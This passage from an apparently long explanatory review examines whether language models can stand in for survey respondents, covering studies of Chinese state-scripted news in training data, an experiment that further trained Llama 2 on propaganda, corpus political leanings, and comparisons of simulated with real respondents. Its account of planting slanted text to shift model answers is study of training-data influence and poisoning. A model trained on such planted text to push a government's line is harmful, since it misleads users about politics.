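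Commercial developers do not publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic could complete phrases from the state material. They selected 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished that material from other web text, and a similar number typical of the web. Each model received the first ten words of each phrase. A completion counted as memorised if it differed from the real ending by less than 40%, measured in single-character changes.

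The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the general phrases. The state phrases were also harder to guess, because their opening words had a wider range of continuations in the corpus. But the researchers chose these phrases because a model would be likely to memorise them, so the rate does not show how much state media was in the training data. Slogans also appear on many kinds of site, so completing one does not show which source the model was trained on. As a stricter check, the team tested random three-sentence passages from widely printed scripts, and the models reproduced some of those too.

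### Training a model on the scripts

The causal evidence comes from an experiment with Llama 2, an older Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. The researchers took the version with 13 billion parameters and continued its training on one of three sets of Chinese text:

- news that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled newspapers, with the same mix of broad topics, years and lengths
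- general web text of similar length

Each set supplied up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens, or about 33 million tokens in all. To save computing power, the team used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It then tuned every version of the model on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction tuning.

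After a model was trained on 6,400 examples of scripted news, GPT-4o judged its new answer more favourable to China's government than its old one almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but the scripts had the largest effect. For instance, the model trained on general web text still answered that China was an autocracy, while the one trained on scripts answered that it was a democracy.

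The 80% figure counts only which answer won, so it could reflect many slight changes. The team also had GPT-4o rate each answer by itself, and scripted news again had the largest effect. The comparison between scripted news and the other state-controlled news is the most informative, because both gave the model similar amounts of extra practice in Chinese and exposure to Chinese news. It is still imperfect, because the topic categories were as broad as "local politics", and the margins of error account for the choice of questions but not for possible differences between training runs.

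An anonymous referee, whose report *Nature* published with the paper, objected that the experiment was unlike real training. Developers mix propaganda with neutral and critical text, whereas the experiment used almost only propaganda. Waight and colleagues accept that they can't tell how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. They add that models tend to be influenced more by the text they are trained on last, and theirs was trained on the scripts just before tuning. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could offset the scripts. The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers about politics, but the change would probably be smaller in a model trained on a balanced Chinese corpus.

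Instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' largest model, but a strong effect remained in Waight and colleagues' model. The order of training may explain part of the difference, because Graf and colleagues mixed their comments into the whole corpus. The language of the tuning instructions may also matter. When Waight and colleagues translated them into Chinese, the scripts had less effect on Chinese answers. If this holds more generally, tuning a model mainly in English may do less to suppress the effect of slanted text in other languages.

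The scripts were in simplified Chinese, but the effect also appeared in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, weaker in Korean, and weaker still in languages such as Russian and Spanish. This order roughly follows the number of tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese.

### Comparing answers across languages

If a controlled press influences a model mainly in the language it publishes in, commercial models should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which prompt produced which answer. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more positive 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for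 other questions. With a language model as the judge, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

The widest comparison covered 37 countries, each chosen because at least 70% of its national language's speakers live there. The team asked four models about each country's government, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. The answer in the national language was more often the favourable one in countries with less press freedom. This pattern was generally absent when the questions were about the United States, so the result isn't explained simply by models writing more positively in certain languages.

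The six studies support different kinds of conclusion:

| Study | Main result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search of CulturaX | 1.64% of Chinese documents overlap with state text | Descriptive |
| Phrase completion | Models complete 3% to almost 10% of state phrases | Descriptive, suggests exposure |
| Further training of Llama 2 | Scripts make answers about China more favourable | Causal for this model and method |
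| Researchers' questions in Chinese and English | Chinese answers are more favourable to China | Causal for prompt language, correlational for state media |
| Real users' questions in Chinese and English | Same pattern | Same as above |
| Comparison of 37 countries | Less press freedom goes with more favourable answers in the national language | Correlational |

The researchers controlled the language of the prompt, so the language clearly caused the difference between the Chinese and English answers. The reason is less certain. Chinese speakers who write online may think better of their government than English speakers do, and censors delete some criticism before a crawler can save it. A free press also tends to publish more negative news about its own country. Waight and colleagues write that no single study is decisive, but that state control of the media best explains all six together.

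That conclusion is reasonable for China, where the team found the text and tested its effect. It is weaker for the other countries because the team did not search a corpus for their state media, though Li and colleagues' counts of state media in languages such as Turkmen lend it some support.

Favourable answers in a silicon sample may also match those of real respondents, who may believe the state media or be afraid to criticise the government in a survey. None of the six studies compared the models' answers with a human survey to find out.

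The models in the paper were already old when it came out, but Waight and colleagues have repeated three of the tests with newer ones on a companion site, and the main patterns persist. Every current model tested completes more of the state phrases, and each still gives more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language is −0.89.

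The new tests also show a weakness in using English as the baseline. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, is the most favourable to China of nine models in both Chinese and English. A model like this could be heavily slanted and still show only a small gap between its answers in the two languages.

Official text other than state media may also have this effect. In a supplement to the paper, the team asked models when children should receive various vaccines, using the main languages of 59 countries. When a country's timing for a dose differed from the American schedule, GPT-4o gave the country's own timing in an estimated 8% of cases if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and in 16.8% if 98% did. In every language, the American schedule was the most common answer. Similarly, a model simulating a respondent from a small group could answer based on what it has learned about a larger one.

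### Scoring a corpus on Supreme Court cases

Whole corpora have political leanings even when no government coordinates the text. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' opinions were closer to those in web corpora or to those of the American public. It used 32 questions about US Supreme Court cases from an earlier survey, in which 1,500 to 2,158 people answered each question. One question was whether states could ban religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Court had sided with the worshippers, and 53.6% of the public agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

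To measure a model's opinion, the researchers collected 30 answers to each question, using six wordings of the prompt, and calculated the share that agreed with the Court. They tested eight models, all tuned to follow instructions.

To measure a corpus's leaning on each case, the researchers searched it for documents containing keywords related to the case. For a case about execution by lethal injection, the keywords included "lethal injection", "capital punishment" and the names of the two parties, and the search returned 206 documents from Dolma, a forerunner of the Dolma 3 corpus. Llama 3 70B then scored each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour) or marked it as unrelated.

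The researchers averaged the scores for each case and converted the average to a number between 0 and 1. If the conversion is linear, an average of 3.4 becomes (3.4 − 1)/4, or 0.6, and the corpus counts as 60% in favour. The 60% is a rescaled average score, not the share of people or documents in favour. A long court judgment counts as much as a short blog post, and ten posts by one activist count as much as one post each by ten people.

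The scoring was moderately accurate. On 80 documents that the researchers also scored by hand, Llama's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with theirs, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Leaving out a random fifth of the documents did not significantly change the results, but this check can't detect a poor choice of keywords.

The clearest results come from two early versions of the Allen Institute's OLMo. Across the 32 questions, the correlation between the model's answers and Dolma's scores was 0.63 for one version and 0.57 for the other. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit to Dolma's scores would account for 40% and 32% of the variation in the answers. These are also the only two models whose exact training corpus the researchers could test. For Llama 3, they used RedPajama, an open corpus that only approximates what Meta used, and for GPT-4o they had no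 documented corpus.

The models' agreement with the public was generally not statistically significant. With only 32 questions, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed modest agreement. Xu and colleagues therefore also used the Williams test, which compares two correlations for the same model. It confirmed that both OLMo versions and GPT-4o were closer to Dolma and two other corpora than to the survey respondents. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democrats, too small a difference to show which it matched more closely. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, and the multilingual model BLOOMZ did not correlate significantly with any of the corpora its developers had reportedly used.

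Llama 3 70B was both the judge and one of the models under test, which creates another difficulty. If it tends to score ambiguous documents in line with its own opinions, the corpora will appear to share those opinions, and other models with similar opinions will match the corpora too. The check against human scores limits this problem but does not rule it out.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

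Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked at broader political issues and sampled far more text. They chose the OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia model families, whose developers used largely separate training corpora. For OLMo 3, they could also examine the text from two stages of tuning, one on example replies and one on preferences between pairs of replies.

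Two language models classified between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The researchers then measured the datasets' stances on eight policy issues, such as a larger welfare state and stricter limits on migration. They calculated each stance as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents supporting a policy and O the number opposing it. For example, 70 supporting documents and 30 opposing ones would give a stance of 0.4.

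To measure the models' stances, the team used 239 political statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. It presented each statement in 72 versions and collected 30 answers to each, or 2,160 answers per statement. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the model's stances and the dataset's across the eight issues.

| Dataset | Model and training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation |
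|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Example replies | OLMo 3, tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preferred replies | OLMo 3, tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

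More than 90% of the documents in every dataset were neutral, but left-leaning documents consistently outnumbered right-leaning ones. In a test on news articles, the classifiers found 75% of the right-leaning articles and only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. For three of the pretraining datasets, the team also counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning, and again found more from left-leaning outlets.

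The correlations were significant for two of the three base models. The exception, Pythia, produced many invalid answers. In OLMo 3, the match was already strong before tuning and became only slightly stronger afterwards, even though the tuning data leaned further left. This suggests that the broad pattern of opinion forms in pretraining, so researchers who use silicon samples can't assume that a model's leaning comes only from its developer's tuning.

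But each correlation is based on only eight data points. For Falcon2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, or from a moderate relationship to a nearly perfect one. The study also has no human benchmark. If most people and most documents support environmental protection, a model could match the corpus only because both resemble public opinion.

### When every corpus looks alike

Choosing models with separate corpora prevents a single shared dataset from producing all the results, but the stances in these corpora were nearly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pretraining datasets. This makes it hard to tell whether a model matches its own training text or web text in general.

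A little arithmetic shows how serious the problem is. If OLMo 3's stances correlate at 0.92 with Dolma 3's, and Dolma 3's correlate at 0.96 with RefinedWeb's, then the correlation between OLMo 3 and RefinedWeb must be at least

0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²) × (1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77.

OLMo 3 would therefore appear to follow RefinedWeb quite closely, although its developers did not use that dataset. Xu and colleagues' results show the same problem directly. GPT-4o correlated significantly with the Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR corpora, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it was trained on any of them.

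Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish a cause. A better test would focus on the issues where corpora differ. For example, the stance on free-market economic policy is roughly twice as strong in The Pile and RefinedWeb as in the two OLMo 3 pretraining datasets. If Pythia and Falcon2 differed from OLMo 3 in the same way, that would be better evidence than a high correlation across all eight issues.

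Correlations also don't measure errors that shift every figure by the same amount, which matter to a pollster. If support for three policies is 30%, 50% and 70% in a corpus, and a model gives 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though each figure is 20 points too high.

### From a model's opinion to a group's opinion

The Llama 2 experiment and the planted brand comments are good evidence that slanted text can change a model's answers. The corpus comparisons are consistent with this happening in ordinary training, but they add little causal evidence. None of these studies had a model answer as a member of a particular group.

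Xu and colleagues and Ceron and colleagues measured something close to the overall support for an opinion in a corpus, or P(V) in the notation of the original silicon sample study. A silicon sample depends on P(V | B), the support among people with a given background. A corpus with twice as much left-leaning as right-leaning text could still represent conservatives accurately, and a politically balanced corpus could misrepresent them if impostors had written much of the text that appeared to come from conservatives.

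The language comparisons come closer to a persona prompt, since prompting in Chinese draws out what the model learned from Chinese text, much as a persona prompt should draw out what it learned about a group. But language is a much stronger cue, because Chinese and English share few tokens, while American retirees and students use almost the same ones. The spread of the Llama 2 effect into Japanese suggests that fake text about retirees could also influence simulated students. If so, the error among simulated retirees might be smaller than the share of fake text implies, because some of the error would appear in other groups. This is speculative, since nobody has tested it with personas.

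Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its main ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mostly in one country. Fake personas aimed at Americans are a poor fit for these conditions because they write in English, and the accounts Alethea studied rarely repeated themselves and sometimes took opposite sides. An operation that kept to one message in a less common language would be more worrying.

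Like fake personas, some of the Chinese scripts hid the author's identity. But a script in a commercial newspaper is presented as journalism, not as the view of a factory worker. The persona test suggested above for planted comments would also work with the retrained Llama 2. Researchers could ask it the same 144 questions while having it answer as a party official, a factory worker and a Chinese student in Canada. If the scripts had shifted the three sets of answers by different amounts, researchers could then check whether real officials, workers and students differ in the same way.

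## How simulated respondents compare with real ones in 2026

The most direct way to check simulated respondents is to ask real people the same questions. The comparison shows how large the errors are and which groups they affect, but not what caused them, because a model's answers for a group can be wrong for many reasons besides impostors in its training text.

In September 2026, Pew Research Center compared simulated survey results with high-quality polls. It gave AI models profiles of the people they were to simulate, then asked these digital twins survey questions. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) answers "not really". The simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that the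 simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

Those two faults can easily occur together. Suppose 65% of one group and 40% of another support a new bus line, but the figures in a silicon sample are 95% and 10%. The gap between the groups is then 85 points instead of 25, and each group looks almost unanimous. A campaign that relied on the simulation would give up on persuading the second group, although 40% of its members already support the line.

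Republicans and Black adults are also close to the groups that the Internet Research Agency's trolls impersonated most, but this is weak evidence that the trolls made models worse at simulating either group. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the open training corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined, for instance, and that alone could make a model worse at simulating Republicans.

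Bad human data is unlikely to explain Pew Research Center's results, because Pew recruits people by drawing home addresses at random rather than using opt-in panels. Pew does have a professional interest in human surveys, and it objects to simulation partly on principle. It accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people for their views.

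### Errors that cancel out in the topline

A sample of simulated respondents can be fairly accurate overall and still be badly wrong about every group in it. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) provides some of the clearest figures. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its abstract mentions 18 models while its main results list about 30. Many of the models are small, and none is as new as the GPT-6 model that Verasight tested later in the year.

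The researchers took 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, and had the models answer as its respondents. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, matched 72% of individual answers. Always guessing the majority answer would have matched about 57%, so the model made roughly a third fewer errors than that method.

Accuracy was higher for answers that a model marked as high-confidence. For EXAONE 3.5 32B, from the Korean company LG, 81% of those answers were accurate, compared with 69% of all its answers. But only 40% of its answers were marked high-confidence, and a pollster who kept only those would no longer have a representative sample.

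The average topline error ranged from 8 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24 points for Tulu 3, a small open model. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 mini missed by 14 points on average, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed by about 10. The draft breaks down GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors by group:

| Group | Human respondents | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 |
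| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 |
| Independents | 5,168 | 16.7 |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 |

The error for each party was larger than the error for the whole sample. This happens when a model is wrong about different groups in opposite directions, because the errors partly cancel out. Democrats made up 44% of these respondents and Republicans 27%. If a model overstated support for a policy by 18 points among Democrats and understated it by 29 points among Republicans, the first error would raise the estimate for the whole sample by 7.9 points and the second would lower it by 7.8.

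This matters for the effect of fake personas because the Internet Research Agency ran right-wing and left-wing trolls at the same time. If each set of trolls had made the simulated opinions of its own side more extreme, the overall survey result might have barely changed.

Verasight has found the same contrast since its first report on the subject. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes that report's main results. The simulated figures for Donald Trump's approval and the generic ballot (which party people would vote for in Congress) were off by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. The error averaged about 8 points for core demographic groups but was as large as 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of humans did.

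Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* later put the same study's error at 4 points for toplines, an average of 10 for subgroups, and up to 30 for the smallest subgroups. The 4-point figure comes from the best case, so it is a poor guide to how accurate an arbitrary model would be.

The questions also favoured the models, since pollsters constantly ask about Trump's approval. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the models in the first study predicted public attitudes poorly on less familiar questions. In the second study, Verasight also had difficulty with other methods, such as training the models further on real human answers.

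### Simulated people unlike any real ones

Simulated respondents could match the real figures for every question, even within every group, and still not resemble real people. A survey also records which opinions each person holds together. Market researchers use these combinations to divide customers into types, and political scientists use them to study whether voters have consistent ideologies.

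Here is a made-up survey of four real people and four simulated ones. All five questions ask whether the person supports a policy:

| Respondent | Admit more refugees | Legalise migrants | Ban assault rifles | Check all gun buyers | Stop changing the clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real 3 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
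| Real 4 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Simulated 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Simulated 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Simulated 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Every policy has 50% support in both the real and simulated groups, so the overall results match. But in the real group, people who want more refugees also want stricter gun laws. In the simulated group they never do, so no simulated person has the same combination of views as any real respondent.

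Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure of this problem, the respondent coverage gap. The calculation starts with the distance between two respondents, which for yes-or-no questions is the share they answer differently. For each real person, it finds the distance to the nearest simulated respondent and to the nearest other real person. The gap is then

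RCG compares how far real people are from their nearest simulated respondent with how far they are from their nearest other real person. It is the 95th percentile of the first distance divided by the 95th percentile of the second.

The 95th percentile is the distance within which 95% of the real people fall. It focuses on the people whom the simulation represents worst, while ignoring a few extreme outliers. Dividing by the distance among real people is necessary because even two human samples never match exactly, and the usual distance depends on the number of questions and respondents.

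In the example, each real person differs from the nearest other real person on one question out of five, a distance of 0.2, and from the nearest simulated respondent on two, a distance of 0.4. The coverage gap is therefore 0.4/0.2, or 2. A simulation as good as a second human sample would have a gap of about 1.

Kumagae, who works for the Japanese advertising group Hakuhodo DY, and Kaneko tested how well six language models simulated American respondents to the World Values Survey (WVS) and the 2024 ANES, using 100 questions from each. The persona prompts described groups that shared zero to eight characteristics, such as women in their thirties, and each model generated 100 respondents per group. The model answered one question at a time and saw up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

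For comparison, the researchers generated respondents with three statistical models that had access to the human answers. The simplest drew each answer independently from the group's real distribution for that question. A Gaussian copula also reproduced how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated. A latent class model divided the group into two types of people, each with its own pattern of answers.

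| Source of the respondents | Coverage gap, WVS | Coverage gap, ANES |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Latent class model | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Independent draws | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199 to 1.275 | 1.277 to 1.370 |
| The same six, after correcting each question's results | 1.126 to 1.150 | 1.178 to 1.232 |

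A score of 1.27 means that the distance in the formula is 27% greater than among real people, not that the simulation missed 27% of the public.

All six language models did worse than independent draws, even though independent draws contain no information about how one person's opinions fit together. The comparison favored the statistical models, however, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for scoring, while the language models received only a description of the group and their own earlier answers. Kumagae and Kaneko present the statistical models as reference points, not direct competitors.

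The last row of the table is a fairer comparison with independent draws. After the researchers adjusted the language models' answers so that each question had the right distribution within each group, the models did better than independent draws. They had evidently learned something about which opinions go together, though less than the copula could extract from the human answers. A pollster without human data can't make this adjustment, because it requires the results that the silicon sample is supposed to predict.

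Standard checks would have missed most of this. On the WVS, Kumagae and Kaneko also measured how far each source's distribution of answers to each question was from the human one. A second human sample, the statistical models and the corrected language models all scored between 0.08 and 0.11. The corrected language models came closest, but they had larger coverage gaps than the copula and the latent class model.

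A check on how answers go together would expose the made-up example above, as long as it examined individuals. One published score compares group averages instead. On the WVS, the independent draws scored 0.994 out of 1, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the human data. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question separately among a group's members cannot change this score, even though it breaks up every real person's set of opinions, because the group's averages stay the same.

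### Too typical or too strange

A model can fail to cover the public because its respondents are all close to a typical member of the group, leaving out people with less common views, or because they combine opinions that real people seldom combine. Kumagae and Kaneko distinguish these cases with a reversed ratio, which measures how far the simulated respondents are from the nearest real ones.

On the ANES, this ratio was between 0.84 and 0.94 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Their simulated respondents were unusually close to some real people but did not represent others. The ratio was between 1.14 and 1.21 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, so some of their simulated respondents were unlike anyone in the human sample. The coverage gap alone does not reveal this difference.

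Fake personas might add to the second problem. A model that learned from the fake Black activists who attacked Hillary Clinton could generate respondents with an unusual mix of views, but so would a model that chose answers haphazardly. A high ratio is therefore a reason to examine the odd combinations, but it is weak evidence of where they came from.

Generating more respondents narrowed the coverage gap only slowly. With 10,000 respondents per group instead of 100, the gap on a subset of the WVS groups fell to between 1.09 and 1.13 for three open models, while independent draws reached 1.003 at the same size. Kumagae and Kaneko extrapolate that the language models would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 respondents per group to reach 1, even though each group has to cover only 100 real people. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because the improvement was already slowing down.

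Adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, changed the gap by at most 0.033 for any model. Showing the model all of a respondent's earlier answers reduced the gap in all twelve combinations of model and survey. More capable models usually did better than their cheaper versions, but no setting beat the copula. The researchers used only the American respondents from each survey and did not test models trained further on survey data, which might do better.

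### Rare groups and the order of the prompt

Companies often recommend simulated respondents for hard-to-reach groups, because finding 500 Black Republicans to interview, for example, is slow and expensive. Shor and colleagues conclude that the models get substantially worse for such groups, but their own table only partly supports this. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was 26.9 points for Black Republicans and 29.0 points for white Republicans, although the survey included more than 30 times as many white Republicans.

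The model did perform worse on Black Republicans by another measure in the table, which appears to be how often it correctly predicted which side of an issue the majority took. It scored 50% for Black Republicans and 83% for white Republicans. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so the human figures could also be off by up to about 9 points on an evenly divided question. The safest reading is that the model did badly on Republicans in general and that its results for Black Republicans were not good enough to use.

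The difference between the parties is much better established. For every model in the draft's party comparison, the median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats. It was 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats with GPT-5 mini, and 33 and 20 with Gemini 3 Flash. This agrees with Pew's result, although the two studies used different questions and models.

Shor and colleagues attribute much of the error to partisan stereotypes. In regressions on the human and simulated answers, they found that the models relied heavily on the party in the prompt. They found much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately. On an overall left-right scale, 26 of 27 models placed the two parties further apart than real respondents did.

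This dependence on party, which the ChatGPT study by Bisbee and colleagues also found, might limit the effect of fake text about retired people, for example, but not the effect of fake text about Republicans.

The draft also tests whether estimates stay stable when only the order of facts in the prompt changes. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 different orders, so that a prompt might mention race before party or party before race. The lowest and highest estimates of support were 6 points apart for increasing border patrols and 20 points apart for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life.

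These are the extremes of 100 runs, so a researcher would normally see a smaller difference. The standard deviations ranged from 1.3 to 4 points. If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, two orders picked at random would differ by 1.5 to 4.5 points on average, depending on the question. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

Even so, a difference of 4 points is as large as many of the opinion changes that pollsters report. It is also larger than some of the effects that fake personas might have, so a researcher looking for those effects would have to control the order of the prompt. Researchers usually do this by randomizing the order for each simulated respondent, as Kumagae and Kaneko did. This prevents a single order from shifting the whole sample, but it cannot show which order gives the right answer.

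GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, and the draft does not include this test on newer ones. The result is a good reason to check a current model for the same problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem is now.

### Fourteen Senate races

Another weakness of most tests is that the right answers may be in the model's training data, because past election results and published polls are widely available online. A model that gives the correct figure for Trump's approval may be repeating those polls instead of inferring what different people think.

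Verasight saw signs of this in a test of a digital-twin system called THESEUS. The system came within about 2 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and on the generic ballot, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Using newer models, combining several models and adding live news did not help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse.

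The 2026 midterm elections allowed a cleaner test, because nobody could have trained a model on the results beforehand. Verasight recorded its simulated forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before election day, then compared them with polling averages from the same date. The company sells human surveys, so the outcome suited it, but it committed to its forecasts in advance and used a recent OpenAI model and a carefully constructed simulated population.

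The simulated forecasts of the margin between the two main parties had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, against 6.4 for the polling averages. This is the square root of the average squared error across races, so large misses count for more. The simulation had the right winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polls in 10.

The simulation and the polls both leaned too far towards the Republicans, by an average of 5.7 points and 3.8 points respectively. This lean explains much of the difference between their errors. Removing it leaves an error of √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or 5.1 points, for the polls. Apart from this lean, the simulation was nearly as good as the polls at estimating how states differed from one another.

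No forecaster could have made that correction beforehand, and judging the national mood is one of the main reasons to run a poll. With 14 races in a single election, part of the gap may also be luck. The scores use preliminary returns from November 5, so the final count could change them slightly.

These elections were a favourable case for simulation in some ways, because party predicts votes very well, past results for each state are public, and Verasight had adjusted its population to match the 2024 vote. The simulated respondents were least accurate for young voters, independents who did not lean towards either party, and people who had not voted in 2024. A persona prompt contains little political information about such people, but an ordinary poll can ask them directly.

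Verasight also compared its simulated groups with the CNN Voter Poll, a survey of real voters. The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small. THESEUS similarly pulled every party group towards an even split. Pew instead found simulated differences that were too large, as did Bisbee and colleagues when ChatGPT rated political groups.

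Differences in method may partly explain this contradiction. In the Senate test, for example, Verasight used each persona's probability of voting for a candidate, so a persona with a 60% chance of voting Republican counted as 0.6 of a Republican vote. If the model had to name one candidate and always chose the more likely one, the same persona would count as a full Republican vote, and a group of such personas would look unanimous.

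The direction of the error depends on the method, so a researcher cannot treat exaggerated hostility between groups as a sign that trolls have influenced the model. Nor is there a single correction that works for every silicon sample. For example, reducing all group differences by a fifth might improve one sample and make another worse.

### Interviews and digital twins

The most encouraging results come from simulations that start with a lot of information about each person. Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans at length and gave a language model each person's transcript. The model predicted that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives the relative accuracy of these simulations as 85%.

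The 85% figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. People often answer the same question differently on another day, so Park and colleagues measured that consistency by asking participants to retake the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers and an agent matched 68%, its relative accuracy would be 68/80, or 85%. The adjustment is reasonable, since a simulation can hardly be expected to reproduce someone's answers better than the person does, but readers who take 85% as the raw accuracy will overestimate the method.

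Including an interview in the prompt plausibly reduces the influence of fake personas on a simulated respondent. When the prompt says only that someone is a Black woman of 60 from Georgia, the model has to infer her opinions from what it has learned about similar people, some of whom may have been invented. A long interview with her supplies much of that information directly, though the model still relies on its training text for anything the interview didn't cover. Nobody seems to have measured how much protection this gives.

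This approach requires interviewing real people first. The agents can then answer further questions on behalf of those 1,000 participants, but they do not remove the need for a representative sample of humans. Kumagae and Kaneko note that Park and colleagues also acknowledge that agents can predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes are related across the sample.

Later assessments of digital twins have been less favourable. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* calls the early results promising but identifies five key distortions in such simulations. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they were modelled on. Pew's simulated respondents were also digital twins, and they did poorly even at estimating the views of the public as a whole.

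These findings do not necessarily contradict Park and colleagues. Some digital twins draw on a long interview and others only on a list of demographic facts, which could make a large difference. It also matters what the twins are used for. A set of twins might give an accurate topline even if many of them were wrong about the people they represent, as long as the mistakes cancelled out. That would be good enough for an opinion poll, but not for a company that wants to know what a particular customer will do.

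### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models may be better suited to predicting how people's answers change. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nature* that the models can predict the results of social science experiments. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show a message to a random half of the participants, and the result is the difference between their answers and those of the other half.

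A model can estimate this difference correctly even when it gets both of the underlying figures wrong. Suppose 40% of real people support a vaccination programme without seeing a message and 46% support it after seeing one. If a model estimates 55% and 61%, each figure is 15 points too high, which would be a terrible result for a poll. But its estimate of the message's effect, 6 points, is exactly right. Models can therefore forecast experiments well and still fail in the ways that Pew and Verasight found.

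The same subtraction would limit the error from fake personas. If invented accounts had raised a group's simulated support for the programme by 5 points, they would probably have raised it equally with and without the message, so the estimated effect of the message would not change. That estimate would be wrong if the fake text had also changed how the simulated group reacts to the message, for instance by making it more suspicious of doctors.

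This advantage does not extend to every comparison. When a researcher compares Republicans with Democrats, the model can make a different error for each party, and there is no reason for the two errors to cancel. That is why Bisbee and colleagues could find reasonable averages in ChatGPT's answers and still get misleading regression results. A model is more reliable for choosing the more persuasive of two messages for the general public than for deciding which message to send to which group.

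## Fake respondents in human surveys, and correction with human data

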